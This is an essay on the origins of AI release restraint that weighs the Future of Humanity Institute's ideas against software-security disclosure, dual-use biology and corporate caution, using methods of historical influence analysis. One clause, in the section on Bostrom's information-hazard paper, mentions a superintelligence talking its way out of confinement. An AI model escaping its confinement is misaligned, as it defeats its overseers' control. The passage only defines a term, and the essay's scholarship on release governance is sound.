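# Where AI Release Restraint Came From: Software Security, Biosecurity, Company Risk Management and the Future of Humanity Institute

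## What release restraint is and what is claimed about its origin

Release restraint is the practice of delaying, limiting or refusing the release of an AI model, its code, its data or a research finding because of the harm it could do. A release norm is an expectation developers share about when such restraint is right and how to carry it out. Some developers publish a model in stages, some let people use it only through the company's own servers, and some announce a model without releasing it.

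People disagree about where the practice came from. One account credits the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a small research group at Oxford University that the philosopher Nick Bostrom directed from 2005 to 2024. FHI wrote about dangerous knowledge and the risks of openness well before AI companies began to hold models back. Other accounts trace the practice to software security, the governance of risky biology, or ordinary corporate caution. The origin matters somewhat in practice, because companies that hold models back out of commercial interest may stop when that interest changes.

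### What a developer can withhold

A developer who releases an AI system makes several decisions. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) groups them into decisions about access to the model, the material outsiders need to study its risks, and the material they need to build a copy.

The research paper and the training code belong mostly to the last group. A paper explains the method, and code and configuration settings spare a copier much of the engineering. Without them, a rival or a criminal has to work out alone how to get the same result. This delays copying, though probably by less once everyone knows that the result is possible. Training data also helps a copier, but outsiders need it to look for bias or private material. Withholding it protects privacy and ownership but limits outside scrutiny.

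The weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, matter most. Whoever has them can run the model, alter it and strip out its content filters, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Some developers give weights only to approved researchers, but Solaiman considers this unreliable because researchers share within their own circles. Weights can also leak. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion on its own servers first, planning to publish the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days.

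API (application programming interface) access lets people use a model through the developer's servers without receiving the weights. The developer can then see who is doing what, limit the number of requests and cut off anyone who misuses the model. This protection is limited, because attackers can do some damage with queries alone, and outsiders have used testing software on OpenAI's API to work out the sizes of its GPT-3 models. A developer can also use a staged release, publishing a family of models from smallest to largest and pausing between them to watch for misuse. The pauses help only if someone uses them, and serious research on social harms takes at least weeks and sometimes years.

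The motive for any of these acts cannot be inferred from the act alone. Solaiman lists competition and intellectual property alongside misuse as reasons for withholding code and training details, and privacy, consent and intellectual property as reasons for withholding data. A company that fears rivals and a company that fears terrorists may treat the same file the same way. Only the second is practising release restraint in the sense used here, which is a large part of why the origin of release restraint is hard to establish.

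Before 2019 the default in AI research was to publish. Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* reported in 2017 that researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest work at conferences and posted it online, sometimes with the code. Many companies closer to the market, however, were more secretive. Openness was partly self-interested, since talented young researchers wanted to show off what they could do and a laboratory that forbade publication would have had trouble hiring them. Solaiman charted prominent generative models from 2018 to 2022 and found openness until OpenAI's staged release of the language model GPT-2 in 2019, then more closed or limited releases, especially for the larger models of big companies. The chart is not exhaustive and does not show what caused the change.

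### FHI and its ideas about dangerous information

FHI opened in 2005 with money from James Martin, an IT entrepreneur who had just made a very large gift to Oxford. The journalist Ough (2025) writes in *The Anti-Catastrophe League* that the seed grant covered a few people for three years and that FHI's early work was mainly on the ethics of human enhancement. AI became a central subject around 2011. That January, Demis Hassabis, whose company DeepMind was then new, spoke at FHI's first conference on AI, according to *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg 2024), the institute's final report, written by one of its longest-serving researchers. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) became a bestseller, and Sam Altman, later the head of OpenAI, called it the best thing he had seen on the risks of AI. At its peak, just before the pandemic, FHI had around 40 staff. Oxford's philosophy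 faculty froze FHI's hiring and fundraising from 2020, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024.

FHI was part of a wider existential-risk community, a network of people worried about human extinction or permanent collapse. It also included the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, much of the effective altruism movement, the funder Open Philanthropy, and independent writers such as Eliezer Yudkowsky. This overlap makes FHI's particular influence harder to establish, because an employee of an AI company could have picked up the same worries from any of them.

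Three of FHI's ideas bear on release. The oldest is the information hazard, which *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause harm. A draft with the same title (Bostrom, 2009) had already given this definition. The finished paper lists many types. A data hazard lies in specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard lies in a general idea, which may be all that a skilled person needs; sometimes showing that a thing can be done is enough. An attention hazard arises when someone points out which of many already public facts is the potent one. In AI, model weights resemble the pathogen's sequence, a paper announcing a new capability resembles the demonstration, and a press release about how dangerous a model is may attract people who want to misuse it.

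Bostrom did not himself apply the paper's terms to AI release. The paper uses "artificial intelligence hazard" to mean a program whose own intelligence makes it a threat, such as a superintelligence that talks its way out of confinement. He said he wanted to create a vocabulary, and he left policy outside the paper's scope. He also wrote that the best response to an information hazard is in many cases no response, and he presented the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz's argument that openness makes a country stronger, even militarily. The paper therefore supplies many terms but little guidance on withholding things.

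The second idea, the unilateralist's curse, comes closer to giving a reason to act. In *The Unilateralist's Curse*, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) considered a group of well-meaning agents, any one of whom can take a step that affects all the others. They showed that if each agent acts on their own judgment, someone will take the step more often than is best.

A small example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose that five laboratories have made the same discovery, that publishing it would do more harm than good, and that each laboratory, judging honestly and independently, has a 10 percent chance of concluding the opposite. The discovery stays private only if all five judge correctly, and the chance of that is 0.9 multiplied by itself five times, or about 59 percent. So the risk of a harmful publication is 10 percent with one laboratory and 41 percent with five. With twenty it is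 88 percent. Nobody has become more reckless; there are simply more chances for one honest mistake. If the five laboratories instead took a vote and published only with a majority, at least three would have to err together, and the risk would drop below 1 percent. (All this assumes independent errors. If the five rely on the same flawed safety test, they will be wrong together, and the risk is 10 percent with or without a vote.)

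Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, compared the unilateralist's curse to the winner's curse at auctions, where the winner has often paid too much because the highest estimate wins. The published version, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, proposes that an agent should give weight to what the others would do and not simply follow its own view. Sandberg adds that institutions able to coordinate everyone's actions would be better still. In *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a critic points out that the philosophers themselves concede that the historical record does not support the principle. For AI, the idea also implies that a laboratory that holds back alone achieves little if the next one publishes.

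The 2017 openness paper is the only one of these works about what AI developers should share. Bostrom's near-term conclusion favoured openness. He reasoned that making software free and publishing algorithms lets more people use them at almost no extra cost, and that a single developer's decision to be more open would plausibly speed up progress, which he expected to be good on balance in the short and medium term. He considered misuse, including cyberattacks, surveillance of dissidents and autonomous weapons, and allowed that a developer might make exceptions where a release would speed up one particular harmful use. But he thought most basic AI research was too general to sort this way, and he did not think these dangers changed the overall verdict.

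Bostrom's case against openness concerns the final stage of a race to build superintelligence, when developers who all have the same algorithms would be close together. If making a superintelligent system controllable takes six more months after everything else is finished, a developer with a comfortable lead has time to do this. In a tight race, a developer who stops to do the work loses the lead to a less careful competitor. Using a safety method that makes a system much slower carries the same risk. Bostrom therefore raised the possibility that a project could start out open and switch to a closed policy at the right time. He also noted that openness a developer can reverse is not a credible promise to share the benefits later. He supported openness about safety techniques throughout.

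This fits the later practice rather badly. Much of release restraint concerns what a person might do next month with a model that exists today, and a developer who followed the 2017 paper closely would have kept publishing for the time being. The paper did give idealistic people a respectable argument for eventually becoming less open. Its ideas also reached people who ran an AI laboratory. Bostrom thanked the three founders of DeepMind, Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, for comments and discussion, along with Miles Brundage, then a research fellow at FHI. This does not show whether the ideas changed what anyone at DeepMind released.

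### How strong a claim, and against what

The claim that FHI is responsible for release restraint can mean different things. The strongest version is that FHI originated the norms, and that without it AI developers would have adopted them many years later or not at all. A more modest version is that restraint was coming anyway and FHI sped it up or shaped it, for instance by getting developers to worry about misuse before a disaster forced them to. The weakest version is that FHI supplied only the vocabulary, and that developers held models back for other reasons and then talked about information hazards because the phrase was already available.

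The first two versions assert influence, meaning that an earlier idea changed what a later person decided. The last is compatible with rationalization, where someone justifies a decision afterward with a reason that did not produce it. Historians have ways of telling influence from rationalization. Finding FHI's vocabulary in a company's announcement supports the weakest version but is very little evidence for the strongest.

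The first rival explanation is that release restraint came from software security. Researchers who find a flaw in a program commonly tell its maker first and the public after a set delay, a practice now called coordinated vulnerability disclosure and formerly responsible disclosure. AI laboratories employ many programmers, who could have borrowed the habit without reading philosophy. The two cases differ because a software maker can usually patch a flaw but an AI developer cannot patch copies of a published model on other people's computers. Solaiman notes that AI developers often do not apply lessons from software directly because the two kinds of system work so differently.

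Another precedent comes from biology. In 2011 and 2012 scientists and governments argued over whether to publish two studies of modified H5N1 bird flu, and the US government drew up rules for what it calls dual-use research of concern, meaning legitimate biology that someone could directly misuse to do serious harm. This rival explanation partly overlaps with FHI's own work. Bostrom's 2011 paper uses published pathogen genomes as a main example, and a note in the 2017 paper compares the AI case with the debate over flu experiments. If AI developers got the idea from biologists through FHI, then FHI was a broker that carried the idea from one field to another without originating it. That would support the middle version of the claim and count against the strongest.

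Release restraint may also come from ordinary company risk management. Firms have long kept valuable things secret and avoided products that could bring lawsuits, bad press or the attention of regulators. As models became expensive to train and possible to sell, companies would probably have stopped giving them away whatever the Future of Humanity Institute had written. This explanation needs the fewest assumptions, and it fits the pattern in Solaiman's chart, where the big companies restricted release the most. It accounts less well for a developer that withholds something it could have sold, or that publicly explains its reasons and asks others to do the same.

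### What Oxford and FHI have claimed for themselves

British funding bodies periodically grade university research, partly on case studies of its effects outside academia, and use the grades to allocate public money. For the 2021 round, Oxford submitted a case study about FHI, *AI: Alignment, Policy and Governance*, which covers impact from 2014 to the end of 2020. Oxford therefore had a financial incentive to make the strong claim in it. The six pieces of underlying research include Bostrom's openness paper and a 2018 report on malicious uses of AI, which several FHI researchers wrote with partners elsewhere. But the case study does not mention GPT-2, which OpenAI released in stages in 2019.

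Oxford's case study makes broad claims about FHI's impact. It cites 250,000 copies sold of *Superintelligence*, three sets of recommendations by British parliamentary groups, contacts with DeepMind and the Bank of England, and an effect on Open Philanthropy's giving. Its closest claim to a release norm is a House of Lords committee's recommendation that applicants for AI research funding should show awareness of how their work might be misused. It also claims a different link to OpenAI. It says researchers at FHI "led by Miles Brundage" contributed to an April 2020 report on making AI developers' claims easier to verify, and OpenAI stated that it would adopt several of the report's recommendations. But the case study's own staff table shows that Brundage had left FHI in August 2018, some 20 months earlier. Since Oxford was willing to claim a link that weak, it would presumably have claimed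 the most famous release decision of the period if it had thought it could.

The omission may have innocent explanations. The form suggests a limit of 750 words for the impact and allows ten corroborating sources, and Oxford would have needed supporting evidence from OpenAI. The GPT-2 decision had also started an argument among researchers, so it may not have seemed like an achievement to advertise. The omission is therefore moderate evidence against the idea that FHI originated the norms. It is very little evidence against the idea that FHI supplied vocabulary, because that influence is too diffuse to put on such a form.

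FHI's final report, which had no word limit and was not written for an assessor, claims somewhat more, but it does not claim credit for any laboratory's release decision. In it, Sandberg counts information hazards and the unilateralist's curse among the basic concepts "originally invented at FHI" that later became almost commonplace. The parting statement on FHI's website makes the milder claim that the institute was "involved in the germination" of both. Sandberg calls the malicious-use report influential. On openness, he says only that the topic became hotly debated after ChatGPT and that Bostrom had laid out some of the key issues in 2017. He also warns that FHI was often not the only early actor and that outside associates frequently did most of the work of building a field. He describes the report as neither unbiased nor complete, so these caveats are stronger evidence than its claims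 of credit.

In one sentence, Sandberg goes beyond concepts and writes that FHI researchers helped other organizations consider their information hazard policies and their approach to specific hazards. This would be direct evidence for the middle version of the claim if any of those organizations was an AI laboratory. But he names none of them, and the work he cites just before is about biotechnology, so there may have been no AI laboratory among them.

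## How historians tell influence from later rationalization

Oxford's and FHI's claims about FHI's effects are testimony from interested parties, and so is an AI company's account of why it held a model back. Historians of ideas often work with such evidence. Poets, philosophers and politicians often name the people who influenced them, and some are mistaken or lying about it.

In *The Limits of Historical Explanations* (1966), the British historian Quentin Skinner concluded that historians have no procedure for turning what people say about who influenced them into evidence of who did. At best, such statements give a clue to the speaker's own biography. A later figure who credits an earlier one may never have read him, and may have heard his views from somebody in between. He may also name a fashionable authority to boast of the connection, or to hide a duller source or a dangerous political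 commitment.

### Skinner's conditions and the objection to them

Three years later, Skinner (1969), in *Meaning and Understanding in the History of Ideas*, set out what a historian would have to show before saying that writer A influenced writer B:

- The doctrines of A and B are genuinely similar.
- B could not have found the doctrine in any writer other than A.
- The similarity is very unlikely to be a coincidence, so that the historian can rule out that B worked the doctrine out alone.

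A must also have come before B, and in a later revision Skinner asked for evidence that B had studied A's work. He thought that some standard claims in the history of political thought failed this test, including the supposed influence of Hobbes on Locke and of Bolingbroke on Burke. He said the mistake happens when an argument in one book reminds a historian of one in an older book, and the historian then supposes that the later writer had the older book in mind.

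The Finnish historian Markku Hyrkkänen tested the conditions on a case where influence looks obvious. Eduard Bernstein was a German Marxist who moved to London in 1888, went to many lectures of the Fabian Society, a group of English socialists who wanted gradual reform, and by the late 1890s had become a reformist himself. Friedrich Engels had feared that the Fabians would win him over, and Bernstein's supporters and opponents later agreed that they had. Bernstein denied it, but many scholars have rejected his denial, arguing that admitting to English ideas would have ruined him politically in Germany. Hyrkkänen (1983), in *Vaikuteanalyysi ja sen vaihtoehdot aatehistoriallisessa tutkimuksessa* (roughly, "Influence analysis and its alternatives in the history of ideas"), accepts that the ideas were similar but finds that the case fails the other conditions. There were many reformist socialists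 around 1900, so Bernstein could have picked up the ideas from any of them. He could also have reached them alone, since he and the Fabians were trying to answer similar questions. Hyrkkänen concludes that historians should stop explaining ideas by influences. Even a proven influence, he argues, would not explain why Bernstein took up these ideas and ignored others he had come across.

Hardly any claim of influence could meet these conditions, and Skinner himself accepted that the one requiring proof against independent discovery is very hard to satisfy. Francis Oakley, a historian of medieval political thought, defended the concept of influence, objecting in "Anxieties of Influence" (1996) that the conditions are too strict to meet. Browning (2010), in *Agency and Influence in the History of Political Thought*, names the philosophers R. G. Collingwood and Mark Bevir among supporters of the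 concept.

Historians can instead trace how an idea was passed on, as Oakley did in his own research on conciliarism, the doctrine that a general council of the church has authority over the pope. *Voluntarism and Conciliarism in the Work of Francis Oakley* (Fasolt 2001) recounts how he followed the doctrine from the fifteenth century to two theologians, John Major and Jacques Almain, who passed it on to the sixteenth, and then to French Protestant rebels and English constitutional debates. Identifying people who passed the doctrine on makes independent discovery a less likely explanation, although it does not rule out that a French Protestant could have thought of it unaided.

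A weaker standard would therefore drop the demand that A be the only possible source. Knight (2012), in *Unit-Ideas Unleashed*, argues that a cause need not be sufficient for its effect, or even necessary, because something else could have played a similar role. On this view, a historian who says that an idea influenced a decision should show that the decision-maker had encountered the idea beforehand, used it while deciding, and then acted in a way that the idea explains better than the alternatives do. This evidence only makes influence probable, so the historian will sometimes be wrong, but Skinner's conditions would be wrong much more often because they would deny influences that really happened.

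### Darwin and Malthus

Charles Darwin's debt to Thomas Malthus is a useful test of both standards, because Darwin described it twice, nearly forty years apart. Malthus, an English economist, had argued that human populations tend to grow much faster than their food supply, so hunger, disease and other checks must hold them down.

Darwin wrote the better-known account in 1876, in an autobiography for his family. He recalled that in October 1838 he happened to read Malthus "for amusement". He had long observed how animals and plants struggle to live, and he saw at once that favourable variations would tend to survive and unfavourable ones to disappear. He had "at last got a theory by which to work". Skinner distrusted this sort of testimony. Darwin was 67 when he wrote it, and a sudden insight from reading a famous author made a better story than a gradual discovery.

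The other account is Darwin's entry for 28 September 1838 in a private notebook on the origin of species. He remarked on how quickly a human population can double and wrote that nobody had clearly perceived the great check on human numbers before "the one sentence of Malthus". He then applied the idea to all of nature. He described a force like a hundred thousand wedges, pushing every kind of adapted structure into the gaps in the economy of nature and thrusting out the weaker ones. He wrote that the purpose of this wedging must be to sort out proper structure.

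The entry provides evidence that no recollection could. It shows that Darwin had read Malthus by a particular day, and it contains his reasoning from Malthus's point about people to a new point about species. Darwin also had nobody to impress, since he was writing for himself two decades before he published the theory.

The notebooks also show that Darwin's autobiography is right about Malthus's influence on him but less reliable about how it happened. The date is slightly off, but the order of ideas matters more. Darwin remembered that he first understood how breeders improve animals by selecting the best ones, and that Malthus then showed him how selection could work in nature. In the notebooks, the clear comparison between breeders and nature and his first compact statement of the theory's principles both come about two months after the Malthus entry. Historians disagree about how to read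 this, but "at once" almost certainly compresses weeks of work into a moment.

Darwin had cut the pages with the Malthus entry out of his notebook, and editors published them only in 1967. Anyone who searched the notebook before then and found nothing about Malthus would have been wrong to conclude that Malthus had not influenced Darwin. The same caution applies to AI companies, because most of their internal messages are not public.

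Even this case, however, fails Skinner's conditions. The September entry also mentions the Swiss botanist Augustin de Candolle, who had described plants as at war with one another, so Darwin had another source for the idea of struggle. He might also have reached natural selection without Malthus, since the Scottish landowner Patrick Matthew had published a version of it in an 1831 book on naval timber. A standard that excludes Malthus's influence on Darwin is too strict to be of much use.

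### Four tests for a piece of evidence

Political scientists use process tracing to test a causal claim about a single case by looking for the evidence that each rival explanation predicts. In *Understanding Process Tracing*, Collier (2011) sorts evidence into four tests, based on whether a hypothesis must pass the test to survive and whether passing is enough to confirm it.

A straw in the wind is evidence that is neither necessary nor sufficient for accepting a hypothesis. If the hypothesis is that FHI's writings led some laboratory to withhold a model, one example would be that the laboratory's founder owned a copy of *Superintelligence*, since plenty of people owned the book and still published everything.

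A hoop test is one that a hypothesis must pass to remain possible. If FHI's ideas influenced the decision, the people who made it must have encountered those ideas beforehand, directly or at second hand. The hypothesis is ruled out if they had not. Showing that they had does not prove influence, because most people who encounter an idea do not act on it. Collier's running example is the Sherlock Holmes story "Silver Blaze", in which someone takes a racehorse from its stable at night and the watchdog does not bark. The dog would have barked at a stranger, so the theory that a stranger took the horse fails a hoop test.

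Smoking-gun evidence is enough to confirm a hypothesis, but a hypothesis can easily be true without it. An internal memo would qualify if it was written before the decision, its argument relied on the unilateralist's curse, and the laboratory changed its release plan because of it. Most laboratories would not publish such a memo, so its absence is only weak evidence against the hypothesis.

A doubly decisive test confirms one hypothesis and eliminates the others. A complete and candid set of minutes, which historians rarely find, might do this because it would have to include the real reason.

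Collier warns against treating these categories as rigid. The political scientist James Mahoney explains that when there is considerable doubt about the strength of a hoop test or smoking-gun test, it becomes a straw in the wind. The hoop test for FHI has this problem because people can pass on ideas in conversation without leaving a record, so a historian who finds no sign of contact cannot be sure there was none.

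Scholars also disagree about how much weight to give confessions. Blatter's *Taking Terminology and Timing Seriously* lists them alongside smoking guns as typical evidence in process tracing, while Skinner would have given them almost no weight. A reasonable compromise is to ask what the speaker gains, since someone who admits to an embarrassing motive has less reason to make it up than someone who claims an admirable one.

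### The same tests with numbers

The American psychologist B. F. Skinner wrote in *Verbal Behavior*, in a passage the B. F. Skinner Foundation reposted in 2025, that a similar passage in an earlier book is not enough to prove borrowing. One must also show that the writer was unlikely to produce the same words for other reasons. This is close to the central idea of Bayesian reasoning, which uses probability to update beliefs. Bennett notes in the newsletter *Qualitative & Multi-Method Research* (2014) that the four tests draw informally on Bayesian reasoning.

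The rule is short. Take the odds that the hypothesis is true before seeing the evidence. Multiply them by the likelihood ratio, which is the chance of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by the chance of seeing it if the hypothesis is false. The result is the new odds. Each of the four tests corresponds to a different pair of chances. All the numbers here are invented for illustration:

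| Test | Chance of the evidence if the hypothesis is true | Chance if it is false | Finding it multiplies the odds by | Not finding it multiplies the odds by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | 60% | 40% | 1.5 | 0.67 |
| Hoop | 95% | 50% | 1.9 | 0.10 |
| Smoking gun | 20% | 1% | 20 | 0.81 |
| Doubly decisive | 95% | 1% | 95 | 0.05 |

Failing a hoop test weakens a hypothesis more than passing one supports it, while finding a smoking gun supports a hypothesis more than failing to find one weakens it.

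Darwin's case shows how the steps fit together, again with invented numbers. The hypothesis is that reading Malthus changed Darwin's theory in 1838. The rival hypothesis is that Darwin reached the theory some other way and credited Malthus later. Suppose a historian is sceptical at first, because ideas about struggle were common at the time, and puts the odds in favour of the first hypothesis at 1 to 2, a probability of 33 percent.

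The historian reads the autobiography first. If Malthus did change Darwin's theory, there is perhaps a 90 percent chance that Darwin would say so in old age. If Malthus did not, there is still a 45 percent chance, because Malthus was a respectable name to cite and people remember events as neater than they were. The first chance is twice the second, so the odds that Malthus changed the theory double from 1:2 to 1:1, a probability of 50 percent.

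The historian then finds a dated notebook entry in which Darwin reasons from Malthus to species. The chance of finding such an entry is only about 40 percent if the hypothesis is true, because people do not write everything down, and perhaps 2 percent if it is false. The ratio of these chances is 20, which raises the odds from even to 20 to 1 and the probability from 50 to 95 percent. Had the historian searched the notebooks and found nothing, the ratio would have been 60 divided by 98, or about 0.61, and the probability would have fallen only from 50 to 38 percent.

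A more sceptical historian might argue that Darwin could already have had the idea and used Malthus only to illustrate it, and so put the chance of such an entry under the rival explanation at 10 percent instead of 2. The final probability is then 80 percent. Using both the notebook and the autobiography may also count the same evidence twice. Darwin kept his notebooks and may have looked at them before writing the autobiography, in which case it adds little to the notebook. Ignoring the autobiography and keeping the original 2 percent gives odds of 10 to 1, or 91 percent.

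Nobody can measure these chances, and real cases will be less neat. The exercise is useful because it makes a historian ask how likely the evidence would be if the favoured explanation were false. Much of the evidence people cite for an idea's influence would be likely even then. A company's use of FHI's vocabulary, for example, barely changes the odds.

### Signs of rationalization

A reason that appears only after a decision may not have caused it. If a company restricts access to a model in March and no one there mentions misuse until critics complain in June, misuse was probably not the reason. This inference is weaker if the company had said nothing publicly about anything, because the reason may have existed for months before anyone made it public. Dated internal documents are better evidence of when a reason arose than announcements are.

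Another sign is a difference between public and private reasons. A company might cite terrorism in public while its managers write to each other about competitors. Private documents deserve more weight, but they are not always candid. Managers who expect a lawsuit write emails with a judge in mind, and employees who want to win an argument choose reasons their boss will like.

The last sign of rationalization is that the decision-maker does not apply the stated reason to similar cases. A laboratory that withholds a profitable model as too dangerous, then publishes an equally dangerous one that it cannot sell, shows that its real concern was commercial. This check is the most practical of the three for outsiders because it requires no access to private papers. However, the cases must be alike in the relevant ways. A developer that withholds one model and publishes a similar one a year later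 may have learned by then that the danger was small.

None of these signs will identify someone who is sincerely wrong about their own reasons, and psychologists have found that this is common. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reviewed the evidence in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one of their studies, shoppers chose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but shoppers picked the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. When the researchers asked why, the shoppers talked about the quality of the stockings. None of them brought up position themselves, and nearly all denied it could have mattered.

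In another study, participants memorized pairs of words and later named a detergent. Those who had learned the pair "ocean" and "moon" were more likely to say Tide, but they said they chose it because it was well known or because their mothers used it. Nisbett and Wilson also found that people who had only heard an experiment described often guessed the same reasons the participants gave. They concluded that people explaining their own behaviour frequently do what an observer would do and pick a cause that sounds plausible.

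Several psychologists thought that this went too far. Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller (1978) pointed out that the researchers had detected the effects by comparing many people, while each participant had only one experience and could not have noticed such an effect. Ben Newell and David Shanks (2014) argued that the stockings experiment shows little about false reports, because position may have changed how good each pair seemed when the shopper looked at it. In that case, "this pair seemed better" was an honest answer. K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon (1980) argued that people who say aloud what they are thinking while they solve a problem are fairly accurate, but people who explain afterwards why they did something often have to infer the reason.

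Nisbett and Wilson allowed that people are often right about why they acted when the real cause is noticeable and plausible. Decisions about releasing an AI model are usually closer to this kind than to the choice of stockings, because groups argue about them for weeks, partly in writing, and everyone involved knows the possible reasons. But the finding is still grounds for caution about interviews, since fear of misuse is the sort of reason a responsible executive would expect to have had. Like Ericsson and Simon's work and Darwin's notebook, it supports preferring what people wrote while they were deciding.

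A rationalization can also influence later decisions. In a 1974 essay on Lord Bolingbroke, who led the opposition to the British prime minister Robert Walpole in the 1720s and 1730s, Quentin Skinner allowed that Bolingbroke may not have believed the patriotic principles he professed. He still had to act in ways that those principles could justify, which limited what he could do. Similarly, a company that withholds one model for commercial reasons but cites safety may find it awkward to release the next one. FHI's vocabulary would then have had some influence on the later decision, though not on the first.

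### Overdetermination, brokers and independent invention

Some decisions have more than one sufficient reason, which philosophers call overdetermination. For example, a company might keep a model's weights private both because it fears misuse and because it wants to sell access, when either reason would have been enough. Asking whether the company would have acted differently without each reason then leads to the absurd conclusion that neither mattered. Overdetermination is probably common in AI, since a closed model often protects both the public and the company's revenue.

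Overdetermination also complicates the arithmetic. The Darwin example had two hypotheses, only one of which could be true. But a 2019 addendum to Collier's article accepts political scientist Sherry Zaks's point that rival explanations do not always exclude each other. Evidence that a company wanted money is therefore not necessarily evidence that it did not fear misuse. A historian should treat "both" as a separate hypothesis and look for cases where only one motive applies, such as a dangerous model with no commercial value or a valuable one that could hurt nobody. The details of a decision can also help, because either motive may lead a company to keep a model closed, but only fear of misuse gives it a reason to warn competitors about the model.

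Brokers such as Major and Almain are easy to mistake for originators, because people who receive an idea remember who told them. Historians can catch this mistake by looking for earlier versions of the idea and comparing details. Brokers may still deserve a good deal of credit, particularly if they connected two fields that had little other contact, but mostly for spreading the idea sooner. If FHI carried the habits of biosecurity into AI, its credit depends largely on how soon someone else would have done so.

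Sometimes people arrive at the same idea independently. In 1922, William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. Knight reports that the philosopher Maurice Mandelbaum made the same point about ideas, comparing them to a technology that archaeologists find a people invented for itself. People who face the same problem with similar tools often find the same answer, and it isn't hard to conclude that something dangerous should not be handed out.

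Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace worked out natural selection independently, Wallace in 1858, but both credited Malthus as an influence. Two laboratories that adopt the same release policy may likewise share a source without having influenced each other.

The best evidence against independent invention is a shared detail that nobody had a good reason to choose. Scholars use shared copying errors to trace which medieval manuscripts descend from which, because two scribes will often both copy a line correctly but will rarely make the same mistake independently. Similarly, an odd procedure, an arbitrary deadline or an unusual phrase that AI shares with another field is better evidence of influence than general caution about dangerous models, which AI researchers could have arrived at on their own.

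### What each explanation of release restraint predicts

All four explanations of release restraint predict that some developers will hold some models back, so that fact alone cannot distinguish between them. Their predictions differ in the details, and it is better to write those down before looking at the cases, because almost any decision can seem to fit a favourite explanation afterwards.

Some of the expectations overlap. A developer who fears misuse and one who wants profit may both stop holding back once a competitor releases something similar, the first because holding back no longer protects anyone and the second because it is no longer profitable. FHI's ideas also conflict, since the idea of an information hazard suggests withholding dangerous things now, while Bostrom's openness paper favours publishing in the short term and closing later. The entries under FHI are based on the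 information hazard and the unilateralist's curse, which makes them somewhat generous to FHI.

| | Future of Humanity Institute | Software security | Dual-use biology | Company risk management |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Timing** | After the deciders have met FHI's ideas, and before any serious misuse | When someone finds a specific flaw or method of attack | After a striking and dangerous result, especially once outside experts or officials object | When models become expensive to train and possible to sell, or after a scandal or legal threat |
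| **Vocabulary** | Information hazards, the unilateralist's curse and races between developers, in private papers from before the decision | Vulnerabilities, disclosure, patches, embargoes | Dual use, research of concern, biosecurity | Liability, reputation and competitors in private; responsibility in public |
| **Who acts first** | Developers with personal ties to FHI, including small ones | Developers with many security staff, or with models that can find flaws in software | Developers of models useful in biology, under pressure from funders, journals or governments | Large companies with valuable products and reputations to protect |
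| **Form of restraint** | Withholding general ideas as well as files; asking other developers to do the same; still sharing safety research | Private warning to whoever can fix the problem, then publication | Expert review, removal of dangerous details, access for approved researchers | Paid access through the company's servers; secrecy about harmless models too |
| **When it ends** | When others have already published the equivalent; otherwise it tightens as models improve | On a set date, or once a fix is available | When reviewers decide that the benefits outweigh the risks, which may be never | When a competitor releases a similar product, or when releasing pays better than withholding |

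## Software vulnerabilities and the 90-day rule

If AI developers took release restraint from software security, their decisions should resemble coordinated vulnerability disclosure. Security researchers argued for about twenty years before settling on this practice, and much of the argument was about how to stop software makers from keeping flaws secret for too long.

### The revolt against secrecy

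In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released the Morris worm, a self-copying program that spread to thousands of computers on the early internet and slowed many to a halt. The US Defense Department's research agency responded by funding a Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT) at Carnegie Mellon University. People began reporting software flaws to CERT, which checked them, told the software's makers and published the details once a fix was available.

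The cryptographer Bruce Schneier (2001) explained that this worked badly because CERT waited for a fix, so a software maker could keep a flaw secret for as long as it liked by not fixing it. Many flaws went unfixed for years, and some makers threatened researchers who wanted to disclose them.

In November 1993 Scott Chasin started Bugtraq, a public mailing list where anyone could post the full details of a flaw without CERT deciding what to leave out. Goerzen and Coleman's *From subversives to CEOs* quotes one of the first replies, which praised a post for containing "exactly the information I wanted to see". Bugtraq became a centre of the full-disclosure movement.

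The movement argued that secrecy mostly protects negligent software makers, while publication embarrasses them into acting. Attackers have sometimes known about a flaw for months or years before the maker hears of it, so hiding the flaw keeps users ignorant but may not keep attackers out. Schneier thought the published details had to be complete, because makers dismissed vague reports as false and reports without working code as theoretical. Microsoft gave the movement many examples. In 1997 a programmer released a tool that extracted scrambled passwords from Windows NT, and the company denied that the tool had exposed a security flaw.

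Schneier explained the dispute with a graph of danger against time. Danger rises when somebody discovers a flaw and again when the news spreads. It rises by orders of magnitude when someone writes an automatic tool that unskilled people can use. It falls after a patch, but never to zero, because many people do not install patches. The total harm is the area under the curve, which he called the window of exposure. Supporters of secrecy try to reduce the curve's height, while supporters of full disclosure try to reduce its duration.

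Critics of full disclosure also had evidence. Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's security response centre, called the practice "information anarchy" in 2001 and listed five pieces of malicious code, including Code Red and Nimda, that people wrote after researchers had demonstrated the flaws the code exploited. Heiser (2001), in *Deconstructing the Myths Behind the Full-Disclosure Debate*, agreed with a conference speaker who complained that researchers were looking for many flaws just to have something to disclose. Others compared the pressure on software makers to extortion.

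Schneier conceded a good deal to the critics. He wanted researchers to give makers a few weeks' warning, and he thought it irresponsible to distribute easy-to-use attack tools. He also opposed publishing flaws in critical systems, such as air traffic control, when nobody could easily fix them and an attack would do serious harm.

Full disclosure probably changed how companies behaved. By 2002 Bill Gates had made security Microsoft's highest priority, and the company was hiring some of the hackers who had attacked it. Goerzen and Coleman's *Wearing Many Hats*, the longer report behind their article, is based on archives and dozens of interviews. Former hackers have a reason to remember themselves as the people who made Microsoft reform, but the archived posts at least confirm that they complained loudly for years beforehand.

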